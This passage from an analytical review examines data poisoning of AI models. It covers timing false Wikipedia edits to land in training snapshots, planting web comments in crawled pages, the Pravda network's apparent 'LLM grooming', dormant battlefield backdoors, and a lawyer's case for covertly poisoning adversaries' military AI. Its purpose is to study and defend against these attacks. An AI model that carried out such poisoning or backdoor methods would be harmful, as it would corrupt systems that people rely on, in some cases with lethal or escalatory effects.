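Wikipedia was vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on complete copies that it makes twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a false edit that is present when an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. Wikipedia copies articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a given one. Roughly a third of corrections took more than an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got false edits into 6.5% of English articles, and the median across the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They thought such rates were unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks offenders. They did not test the estimate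 by making edits.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison datasets, and found none. In one dataset, a single domain had both a new owner and new pictures, but the owner was a speculator showing advertisements. Their search of LAION-400M was less thorough, because they examined only a few thousand of the more than four million domains that had at least one changed picture.

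### What changed after the warning

The remedy for image lists is to publish a hash of every picture, so that downloaders can discard any file that has changed. After Carlini and colleagues recommended this to the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added hashes, and the most popular downloading program gained an option to check them. But three large datasets released later in 2023 did not include hashes.

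Even where hashes exist, developers have a reason to ignore them. One of the older datasets began with 3.3 million pictures, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes, because websites resize and recompress images. A developer who insisted on a match would throw away 1.8 million pictures, almost all of them harmless.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, or waiting a day before finalising each copy to include trusted editors' corrections. They calculated that waiting a day would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness. Neither remedy works for a general crawl of the web, because there is no trusted version of the web to compare it with.

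### Comments under other people's articles

Language models learn mostly from such crawls. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of a crawl an attacker could reach just by posting comments on other people's websites. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that most developers use, replaced the real comments with text of their own, and ran the pages through the filters used to build an open training dataset. Of all pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages concerned then passed the filters. The probability that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

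0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the same dataset. An attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned documents through. One who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, because the first factor would no longer apply.

These figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. Nobody posted a real comment, so the simulation doesn't measure how many comments moderators would have deleted before the crawler arrived. The planted comments also averaged about 38 words, while the 250 documents that made language models write gibberish were many times longer. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, so plausible propaganda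 is more likely than random symbols to survive this step.

They then trained small language models on text with traces of comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models picked up the preference. Ordinary fine-tuning afterwards removed much of it, especially from larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. If the trend continues, a commercial model hundreds of times larger would keep very little, though nobody has tested this. The preference was also always active, so the experiment provides little evidence about a backdoor with a rare trigger.

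### The Pravda network

A group of pro-Russian websites known as the Pravda network may already be trying to influence language models through public text. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes how an open language model was built, puts the network at more than 190 websites, and the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts it at about 150. Both put its output in 2024 at over 3.6 million articles. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), the network only republishes material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources.

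The American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, suggested that the network's intended readers were machines and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The group inferred this from the network's behaviour. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the group's researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots reproduce propaganda. Later writers have often treated the intent as established.

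In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that chatbots were repeating the network's claims. It had tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, and they repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time. The Alliance for Securing Democracy writes that the chatbots echoed "at least 207 provably false claims", but NewsGuard tested only 15 stories, so the number must refer to what the network had published. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab also found chatbots citing the network.

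Later testing gave a much less alarming result. Researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 about known Kremlin claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and about 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sources. The researchers found little evidence of grooming and considered a simpler explanation, the "data void". When reliable outlets have written nothing about an obscure rumour, a search for it finds only the sites that spread it.

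The two results are not directly comparable, because the tests used different chatbots, different claims and probably different question wording. Both tests measured how chatbots handle falsehoods that the researchers already knew about. A person asking ordinary questions about the war in Ukraine would presumably encounter those falsehoods less often.

### Training or live search

The evidence on the Pravda network's influence on chatbots fits live search better than the corrupted training data that several accounts describe. Meduza's headline refers to training data, but the NewsGuard statement Meduza quotes is about "retrieved data", meaning pages that a chatbot looks up when someone asks a question. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article probably found it through search. If the article is newer than the model, it can't have been in the training data.

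Asking the same questions with search switched off could separate the two explanations. If the false answers disappeared, search would be the cause, whereas if they persisted, the claims would be in the model's parameters. Some claims might reach a chatbot by both routes.

Government material reaches training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) compares web data used for language models with 118 million state media articles. State media accounts for a modest share of most of the web data, but a large share in several languages with little online text, including 17.8% in Uyghur. An intelligence service that used a general language model to read Uyghur sources would therefore rely on a model that had learned much of its Uyghur from governments, presumably mainly China's. This requires no secret operation, since the governments publish openly for their own purposes.

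Developers can exclude known propaganda sites from training data, but this removes only some of the propaganda. TildeOpen's developers excluded domains under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language text more strictly on certain topics. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained readers checked 2,183 search results in nine languages for recurring Russian propaganda claims. A blocklist missed most of the documents that supported such claims, because many were on mainstream websites. The best language model tested as a detector did better, with an F1 score of 0.73, but smaller models often misclassified articles about a claim as endorsing it.

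The Pravda network shows that somebody is willing to publish misleading text on a very large scale for years. But it is a poor model for a hidden wartime flaw, because its claims have no trigger and anyone can test for them in peacetime by asking a chatbot.

### NORAD's false attack, 1979

The remaining cases show how data faults surface when people have only minutes to act. None involves a known saboteur, so they are not evidence that anyone has planted such a fault. Most of the systems predate modern machine learning and followed rules that engineers wrote.

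On 9 November 1979, a test scenario that had got into the live warning system made screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, show a massive Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon, at its reserve command centre and at the headquarters of the American nuclear bomber force. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president aboard.

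The scenario was designed to look like a real attack, as a good test should, and the computers processed its messages in the same way as genuine ones, so the system had no basis for rejecting it. NORAD also lacked a separate centre for testing software, so a mistake during a test could reach the screens commanders relied on. No such mistake had yet been serious enough to force a change.

Officers ended the alarm after they checked with the radar stations and looked directly at the satellite data, neither of which showed any missiles. The episode lasted about six minutes. The agreement among the four command centres did not confirm an attack, because all four got their data from the same source. Two AI models derived from the same earlier model can share a flaw in the same way. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate site.

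The officers had access to the raw data, so they could compare the processed warning with what each sensor had recorded, and they knew how to read both. If an AI model combined all the sensor data into a single estimate and staff no longer practised reading each sensor separately, the same check would take longer or would not happen.

### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, then of four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. Relations between the two countries were very bad, since Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

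Investigators later concluded that the satellite's sensor had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flame of a rocket. To guard against reflections, the designers had chosen orbits from which the satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, with dark space behind any rising missile. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the clouds and one satellite briefly lined up so that reflected sunlight reached the sensor anyway. The system had been in service for only about a year, so it had operated under few of the possible alignments. This was distribution shift in a system without machine learning, because the designers had not tested it under the conditions it encountered that night.

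The computer gave the alarm its highest level of reliability, but Petrov reported it as false. In later interviews he said he had been far from certain. He had expected a real attack to begin with hundreds of missiles instead of five, he didn't fully trust such a new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. The last reason was weak at first, because the radars could not have detected missiles until they rose above the horizon several minutes later.

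The common claim that his decision prevented a nuclear war goes further than the evidence. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would also have had to weigh the alarm. He clearly used knowledge that the system lacked about how a war would probably start. An adversary who planted a false alarm could exploit the same reasoning by making the simulated attack large enough to be plausible.

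### RYaN: reports that confirmed a fear

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers in London and other capitals had to watch, for example, how many windows in government buildings were lit at night and whether the authorities were collecting unusual amounts of blood.

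The data were poor because of how Moscow asked for them. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They sent alarming observations because Moscow had ordered them to. Moscow read the reports as support for its fears and asked for more.

True reports can create a false picture when others are left out. Suppose that many windows at a defence ministry are lit on 30 nights out of 100, for routine reasons such as budget work and cleaning. If local officers report only those 30 nights, headquarters receives 30 warnings and no reassurance. Every report is correct, as every label is in clean-label poisoning, so checking them one by one would not reveal the omission. To notice it, headquarters would have to ask how often the windows were lit in an ordinary year, but nobody had a reason to find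 out because it had built the programme to collect warnings.

RYaN also had a computer model. According to an American intelligence review completed in 1990 and declassified in 2015, the KGB used some 40,000 weighted factors to score Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. The KGB considered 60% enough for safety, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45%. The weights are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the skewed reports affected that figure. Presenting the fear as a number may still have made it look more objective than it was.

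Nothing inside the programme corrected the error. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert. The exercise ended on schedule. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack, and the argument that they did relies heavily on Gordievsky. If RYaN did contribute to the danger, the remedy came from outside the programme, when London and Washington learned from Gordievsky's spying how their actions looked from Moscow.

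Of all these cases, RYaN is the closest to poisoning in its effect, because the bad data accumulated over years and favoured one conclusion. But the people who supplied the data were following instructions from the organisation they misled. An adversary who understood such a programme could add to the distortion by faking the signs it monitored, for example by leaving lights on.

### The Patriot and the Tornado, 2003

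On the night of 22–23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The Patriot's software had classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because it was descending towards the battery as such a missile would.

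The British board of inquiry found that the rules for this classification were too broad. They covered the many types of anti-radiation missile worldwide, although the threat from Iraq was much narrower, so a friendly aircraft on its way to land could fit them. As a second safeguard, the Tornado should have identified itself as friendly by answering the battery's electronic query, but the board found no evidence that its equipment for doing so was working. The crew had checked the equipment on the ground and apparently did not know of the fault.

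The problem had escaped notice partly because the Patriot crews' training concentrated on general threats and quick reactions, and paid little attention to false alarms. A missile test measures whether the system recognises missiles, but not how often it will mistake aircraft for missiles when hundreds of friendly flights pass overhead every day.

The Patriot crew believed the missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide. The battery had limited contact with its headquarters, which might have had a better picture of friendly flights. The crew kept a human in the loop, but that human's only information about the target came from the system that had misclassified it. The problem was not corrected quickly enough after the first death, and on 2 April another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

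A backdoor that made a system classify one type of friendly aircraft as a missile would look much like the Tornado case in the first hours. Investigators could recognise that case as an accident because the board could read the rules engineers had written for the Patriot and see that they were too broad. A neural network has no such rules to read, so investigating its mistake would take longer and might be inconclusive.

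### A targeting model that was confidently wrong

In 2021 an American general, Daniel Simpson, described a test of an experimental Air Force program for recognising missiles on the ground. The program had learned from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. When the Air Force gave the program data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right only about 25% of the time.

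*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* makes clear that the 90% was the program's confidence in its answers, although people often retell the case as that of a model believed to be 90% accurate. Nobody had measured the figure as a success rate. Engineers call a model calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Here the gap between confidence and accuracy was 65 percentage points, so an operator who trusted the confidence score would have expected 10 mistakes in 100 detections and got about 75. A second picture from the same angle would not have helped the operator much, because the program would usually have made the same mistake again.

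Simpson blamed the training data, which had not prepared the program for the second sensor's view. The fault stayed hidden as long as the test conditions matched the training conditions. The Air Force found it by trying a second sensor before fielding the program. Developers use artificial pictures to fill such gaps because real pictures of Chinese and Russian missiles from every angle are hard to get.

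The US military's Maven system, which is already in use, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Developers have worked on Maven since then, so these figures may no longer hold. They still show that an armed force will use software whose accuracy drops sharply in bad conditions. A small loss of accuracy caused by poisoned data would be hard to notice among such large natural drops.

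### Old records in a fast campaign

During the American campaign against Iran in 2026, a missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people. Many critics at first blamed AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people instead. A Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, found that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school.

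The fault lay in an ageing target database whose deficiencies were known but uncorrected. Congress's auditors had pointed them out in 2020, and the database's automated replacement was years behind schedule. American forces hit over 3,000 targets in the first days of the campaign, and that pace made the fault more dangerous. There had already been warnings that the staff who review targeting decisions had too little funding.

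Some targeting experts now want software to compare military records automatically with public services such as Google Maps. Such a check could well have flagged the school. It would also make targeting depend partly on data that outsiders can edit, so an adversary might try to protect a military site by getting it listed as a clinic. A careful system would use the public map only to prompt a person to review the target again.

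### The Chinese ship

The false report that almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026 is the most recent case, and the only one that involved a language model. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their story relies on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Neither the Pentagon nor the command that the original intelligence came from had commented.

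Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the sequence of events. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format this conclusion as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. By the time anyone questioned it, armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air.

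The error had gone unnoticed partly because the report was formatted like the others that commanders are used to relying on. Officials looked at it more closely only shortly before the operation, found that AI had produced its contents, and called off the boarding. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

It is also unclear what went wrong inside the chatbot. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the conclusion a hallucination, meaning the model made it up. A misleading public document among the chatbot's sources or a misread intercept could have produced the same answer. No account suggests sabotage. Nobody has said publicly whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and outsiders can't rule out any of these causes without its records.

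The sources also told CNN that comparable errors had happened before. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that different parts of the American government use different tools under different safety standards, with no common procedure for verifying the tools' output. If the analyst had been required to attach the original cargo list and the chatbot's sources to his report, the next reader could have found the mistake before any aircraft took off.

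## Strategic studies since 2020: covert use, deterrence and escalation

Since 2020, strategists and lawyers have asked whether a state could deliberately plant a fault like those behind the accidents in a rival's military AI, whether it should, and how the rival would behave if it suspected this. They reason from doctrine, law, scenarios and expert discussion, so they can tell us more about motives and consequences than about whether the attack would work.

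### Hershkovitz's dormant flaw

Hershkovitz gives the fullest account of a flaw meant for a crisis. In this scenario, an adversary corrupts a dataset or a model long before any fighting. The flaw spreads as units and agencies copy, update and share the model, but it has no effect until a condition arises that occurs only in mobilisation or combat. The failure then looks like ordinary error, so the victim can't quickly blame anyone. Hershkovitz calls this a form of "strategic preparation of the battlespace", the work armed forces do in advance to make a later operation easier.

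His study is part of a project on foreign influence supported by Israel's National Cyber Directorate and the defence ministry's research directorate. Both have a professional interest in the threat, which is a reason to examine the basis for each part of his argument, though not to dismiss it.

The claim that a model can carry an inactive flaw is well supported. Hershkovitz cites reviews of backdoor research and the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, although the flaw in that experiment appeared when a user fine-tuned the model, a very different trigger from a mobilisation. The claims about crises and deniability have much weaker support. The three works he cites for them include an article on the ethics of autonomous weapons and the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an opinion article in which Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, urges his government to use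 the method. Hershkovitz also presents the stop-sign sticker as a trigger that can activate "latent poisoning", but the experiment he cites, by Eykholt and colleagues, involved no poisoning.

He also combines two kinds of flaw that behave differently. He writes that a dormant flaw stays invisible until it is activated, yet he expects it to erode readiness beforehand by skewing plans and assessments. Only a bias that is always present could cause that earlier damage, and such a bias could be discovered in peacetime, so a single flaw probably cannot give an attacker both secrecy and years of gradual damage.

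### Whether anyone can deter it

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act, either by threatening to punish him or by convincing him that he would fail. Hershkovitz sees a "deterrence deficit" in data poisoning, because defenders who can't detect a flaw in peacetime can't show that they know about it or punish the attacker for it before he uses it.

This is partly right. A threat of punishment doesn't require the defender to find the flaw in advance, only that the attacker should expect to be found out eventually. If he gains B from the flaw, loses C when he is caught, and is caught with probability p, the threat works when

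p × C > B

Suppose the attacker's gain, B, is 10 and the punishment if he is exposed, C, is 40. He should hold back if he thinks the chance of exposure, p, is above 25%. A dormant flaw lowers p, as Hershkovitz argues, but it also lowers C, which may matter more. If the victim learns of the flaw in the first week of a war, it is already fighting the attacker with most of what it has and can add little further punishment.

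An army can still reduce what an attacker stands to gain by using several differently trained models and practising working without them, whether or not it ever finds a flaw. Hershkovitz similarly recommends that governments assume partial compromise and build systems that can withstand it.

A planted flaw can help an attacker fight a war, but it is almost useless for preventing one. Displaying a missile can deter an enemy, whereas a planted flaw loses its value once the enemy learns of it, because the enemy will withdraw or retrain the model.

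That secrecy could make war more likely. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that states which would both do better by bargaining may still fight if one has private information about its strength and can't credibly share it. Imagine two states that dispute territory worth 100, with a war costing each of them 10. Both believe that each has a 50% chance of winning everything. Then one state plants a flaw that it believes raises its chance to 80%. It now expects 80 − 10 = 70 from a war and will accept no less in a negotiation. The other state knows nothing of this and expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so it will give up at most 60. No division satisfies both. (The figures are invented.)

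RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study of military command and control for the British Foreign Office, defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force. By that definition, a planted flaw is destabilising once the state that planted it believes it provides such an advantage, even if the flaw would never have worked.

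### Conti's case for American poisoning

Conti wants the United States to corrupt the AI of its adversaries, specifically China and Russia, before it reaches the battlefield. He argues that both increasingly use AI for reconnaissance and targeting, and that a drone that misidentified American vehicles would give American forces an advantage without open confrontation. He also expects poisoning to take few resources, while defending against it would take many because the defender has to check everything.

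Conti thinks an insider in the foreign development effort would poison the training data more effectively than a network intruder. The insider could tailor the flaw to the particular system, and investigators would struggle to trace it. But Conti also calls a compromised engineer the most difficult and riskiest option, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that poisoning is cheap. A government may spend years recruiting such an agent, who faces prison or death if caught.

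To show that such access is realistic, Conti cites Paul Scharre, an American writer on military AI. Scharre notes that China produces more AI talent than any other country and that over 90% of the Chinese students who take AI doctorates in the United States stay afterwards. If anything, the second point weakens Conti's argument, because researchers who settle in the United States are not working in Chinese military laboratories. A policy of recruiting from this group would also bring suspicion on thousands of people who have nothing to do with either country's armed forces.

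Conti wrote in a personal capacity while a graduate student at the army's law school, and the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy does not endorse what it publishes. His article shows that an officer can make this proposal openly, but it is not evidence that the United States has adopted it.

### The authority for a covert operation

Conti's legal argument starts from Title 50 of the US Code, which covers war and national defence. That title defines covert action as an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without acknowledging the American role. The president must approve the operation in a formal "finding", and the administration must notify Congress. Poisoning a foreign targeting model seems to fit the definition. Conti suggests that an intelligence agency could lead with technical help from the Pentagon, and cites the 2011 raid that killed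 Osama bin Laden as a precedent for such cooperation.

He also cites a Pentagon manual on intelligence activities, which he reads as permitting access to foreign military technology in peacetime. He acknowledges that the manual doesn't define particular cyber techniques. Permission to study a foreign system does not clearly include permission to sabotage it, so his argument has to depend mainly on the presidential finding.

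He doesn't discuss Title 50's exclusion of "traditional military activities" from covert action. In 2018 Congress declared that clandestine military operations in cyberspace belong in that category. The Pentagon could therefore argue that it may poison a model through a network on its own authority, without a finding and under the supervision of different congressional committees. An operation that relied on a recruited agent would fit the exception less well. How the flaw was planted could decide which officials had to approve the operation, even if the flaw's effects in war were the same.

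This work does not settle how international law treats data poisoning. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, asks whether NATO would count poisoning an adversary's data as an offensive cyber operation, and leaves the allies to decide. If they decide only after one of them has been caught poisoning data, the adversary will already have formed its own view of the act.

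### The law of armed conflict as a guide

The law of armed conflict governs how belligerents fight. Conti accepts that it doesn't bind intelligence operations in peacetime, but he would apply three of its principles anyway, to keep an operation defensible from its preparation through to its use:

- Under distinction, which separates military from civilian targets, planners would corrupt only military systems, such as those for reconnaissance, targeting and command.
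- Under proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain, they would design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations.
- Under necessity, they would need a concrete military advantage. Conti warns them against promising certain misidentification and speaks only of making it statistically more likely.

This is a sensible discipline for planners, but it probably understates how far the law applies. A flaw planted in peacetime takes effect in war, when the law is binding. If American forces displayed the trigger on the battlefield, lawyers would judge that act by the ordinary rules, and it would matter little that the preparation had been voluntary.

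The condition on triggers requires a precision that experimenters have not reliably achieved. The vehicle detectors that Liezenga and colleagues poisoned often gave the attacker's answer when no trigger was present, and the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer* sometimes appeared in response to a related word. The danger to civilians also depends on which error the attacker chooses. If enemy software fails to detect a tank, the immediate result may be that nobody fires. If the poisoning has made the model less able to distinguish tanks from lorries, the enemy may fire at lorries.

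Poisoning could also raise a problem of perfidy, which Conti does not discuss. Armies may lawfully use camouflage and decoys, but they may not kill or wound an enemy by pretending to be civilians. Suppose a trigger makes an enemy's software label an American tank "civilian truck", and the tank then destroys the unit that relied on the label. The crew has not disguised the tank from human observers, but the enemy held its fire because it believed the tank was a civilian vehicle. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether deceiving the software counts as feigning civilian status. A trigger that produced the label "no vehicle" would avoid the problem.

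### The risks Conti concedes

Conti expects retaliation in kind, and he thinks the United States is particularly exposed because its military and defence-related software relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. This weakens his case considerably. If both sides adopt his policy, the side with more AI in service and less control over its data stands to lose more, and by his own account that may be the United States.

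He also concedes that a corrupted system could harm civilians and that the adversary might blame the United States, especially if it found evidence of tampering. He proposes careful targeting, ethical oversight and information campaigns prepared in advance. But a government can't easily prepare a public defence of an operation it intends to deny. The adversary could also blame its own mistakes on American poisoning, and Washington would have trouble disproving the charge if it was known to run such a programme.

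His account of the benefits conflicts with these precautions. He treats a misfire as a danger that planners should avoid when he discusses proportionality, but in discussing strategy he lists misfires among the useful effects of poisoning because they weaken the enemy in battle. Whether a misfire is dangerous or useful depends on where the weapon lands, and whoever poisoned the data doesn't control that. Homeland Security Newswire also warns that a state that meant only to fool a targeting system could cause economic losses, civilian harm and escalation.

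Conti expects the attacker to gain however the adversary responds. An adversary that loses confidence in its AI returns to slower human decisions, and one that keeps using the corrupted system performs badly. He leaves out the possibility that the adversary finds and repairs the flaw, and ends up with better defences and a captured agent.

### What the planter cannot check or undo

An attacker who has planted a flaw has to decide years later whether to rely on it, without being sure that it will work. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that similar uncertainty has limited cyber operations in general. Attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, which is partly why cyber weapons have nearly always served tactical purposes, despite long-standing predictions of strategic ones. He expects AI to increase their strategic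 potential, mainly by relieving the shortage of expert staff. That would help an attacker plant flaws, but it would not let him check whether a flaw was still present inside a closed military network.

Suppose the victim retrains its model once a year and the flaw has an 80% chance of surviving each time. The chance that it still exists after five years is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The 80% figure is invented, and the real one could be much higher or lower. The attacker could check whether the flaw is still there by displaying the trigger where the victim's sensors would record it and watching for a reaction. But the victim might notice the test, and a working flaw may produce no visible reaction.

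This doubt eases the bargaining problem. In the example of the disputed territory, the flaw raised the planter's chance of victory from 50% to 80%. If he thinks there is only a 33% chance that it still works, his expected chance of victory is about 60%, so he expects about 50 from a war after subtracting its cost. The other state was willing to give up as much as 60, so a peaceful bargain is possible again. The danger remains if the planter overestimates the chance that the flaw still works, as an intelligence service that has spent years on an operation may well do.

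A state that plants a flaw in an adversary's military AI cannot easily remove it later. The adversary may sell the poisoned system to a third country, or share the model with an ally that the first state does not want to harm. If relations improve, the first state can leave the flaw in place and hope that nothing triggers it, or disclose it and admit to espionage. An army that lays a minefield, by contrast, can keep a map and hand it over after a ceasefire.

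### Tampering with nuclear warning

A successful poisoning operation could do the attacker the most harm if it targeted nuclear early warning. In June 2025 Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI analysed how non-nuclear military AI might contribute to nuclear escalation. Their study is based on published research and discusses attacks on AI in general terms, without singling out poisoning. They distinguish deliberate escalation from two unintended kinds: inadvertent escalation, in which a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental escalation, which results from a mistake or an unauthorised act.

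Data poisoning could cause inadvertent escalation because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, which strategists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An adversary that poisoned the software analyzing their data would be tampering with nuclear warning, even if it wanted only to hide a conventional missile strike. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe a similar case, in which a cyberattack on a space system that supports both kinds of forces leads the victim to respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. RAND also found, in its 2026 study of attacks on military AI, that entanglement increases the risk of hitting nuclear command systems by accident.

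The victim's fear would be reasonable. Blinding a warning system is most useful to a state that is about to strike, so discovering the tampering is evidence that a strike is coming. Suppose that officials in a crisis put the chance of a nuclear first strike at 1%. They believe that an enemy planning one would have tampered with their warning system with a probability of 50%, and that an enemy not planning one would have done so with a probability of 2%. If they then find tampering, the chance of a strike rises to

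0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 20%

The figures are invented, but any figures that make tampering much more likely before a strike would produce a similar jump. The enemy may have planted the flaw ten years earlier, under a different government and with no plan to use it, but officials in a crisis would be as unsure of the enemy's intentions as the government in Hoffman's scenario is.

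The danger varies by country. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that Russia and the United States keep some nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes on warning of an attack. China and India, which have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, typically store their warheads apart from the launchers in peacetime, which gives them longer to find out what has happened. States with small arsenals, such as North Korea or Pakistan, might fear that better AI will help an enemy find and destroy their weapons, and expecting to lose them would give these states a reason to use them early.

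There is also some evidence of restraint. Chernavskikh and Palayer mention that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian bomber bases and a strategic early-warning radar. These were open physical attacks on nuclear-related targets, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to see the strikes as the start of a nuclear attack, whereas it could not rule that out if the United States carried out similar strikes.

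### A NATO study that finds nothing new in kind

Kunertova is less alarmed than Hershkovitz. Her study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, was produced with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. It drew on published documents, expert interviews and a closed workshop in Washington, where policy specialists and scholars spoke on condition of anonymity. She concludes that the vulnerabilities military AI creates are of the same kind as existing cyber risks, but that their consequences differ once commanders depend on the software.

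Her report describes how an adversary could poison training data with false labels or hidden triggers. The interviewees and workshop participants thought four other actions were most likely: blinding the sensors on reconnaissance platforms, confusing algorithms with misinformation, damaging undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They also judged people to be the most vulnerable part of military AI, followed by data and algorithms, with computing hardware the least vulnerable.

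The ranking shows which attacks a selected group of experts expects, and these may not be the ones that would do the most harm. It nevertheless fits RAND's doubts in 2022 about the feasibility of many attacks on AI. The last item on the list overlaps with poisoning, since someone who can spy in a supplier's laboratory may also be able to alter its data.

The claim that poisoning is nothing new in kind is accurate about how attackers gain access. They reach training data through insiders, suppliers and networks, as they would anything else of value. The claim is less accurate about what happens after an attack, because removing a backdoor from a neural network is much less certain than removing malicious code from ordinary software. Good cyber security would keep out many poisoners, but an army could not use it to find out whether one had already succeeded.

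The workshop also examined escalation through a scenario in which a fast and lethal swarm of AI-enabled drones attacked the Baltic region. Participants preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons. They considered it unacceptable to detonate a nuclear weapon over NATO territory to disable electronics. The use of AI in the attack hardly affected their judgement, which depended on the target, the physical damage and the casualties.

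If real governments think the same way, they might react mildly to finding a dormant flaw, since it has caused no damage or deaths. That would make escalation after a discovery less likely, but attackers would also learn that planting a flaw is fairly safe. However, the scenario involved an open attack whose source was obvious, so it can't show how the same people would respond to a failure that might have been an accident.

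### RAND's study and the problem of ambiguity

A RAND Europe study published on 29 September 2026 finds that doubt about whether a failure was deliberate can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. As attack tools spread to non-state groups, the number of possible suspects grows. A government whose targeting software failed during a crisis would have to consider a software fault, a hostile state, an armed group, or one of these posing as another.

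RAND also finds that attacks on AI may shift the balance between offence and defence towards the attacker. One reason, according to the European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, is that an attack often takes less expertise and money than designing and training the system, and that making a system more resistant to failure often reduces its performance. For secret military models, the claim about expertise and money is hard to reconcile with Conti's view that the most reliable method is also the hardest. The attack itself may take little of either once somebody has access, but getting access can take a great deal.

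RAND recommends that governments draw clear red lines and set up channels for talking to adversaries, which would provide the signalling that Whyte found missing from American doctrine. Chernavskikh and Palayer similarly suggest hotlines and notification arrangements. RAND also recommends that governments prepare fallback options, share information with allies and investigate the causes of serious incidents.

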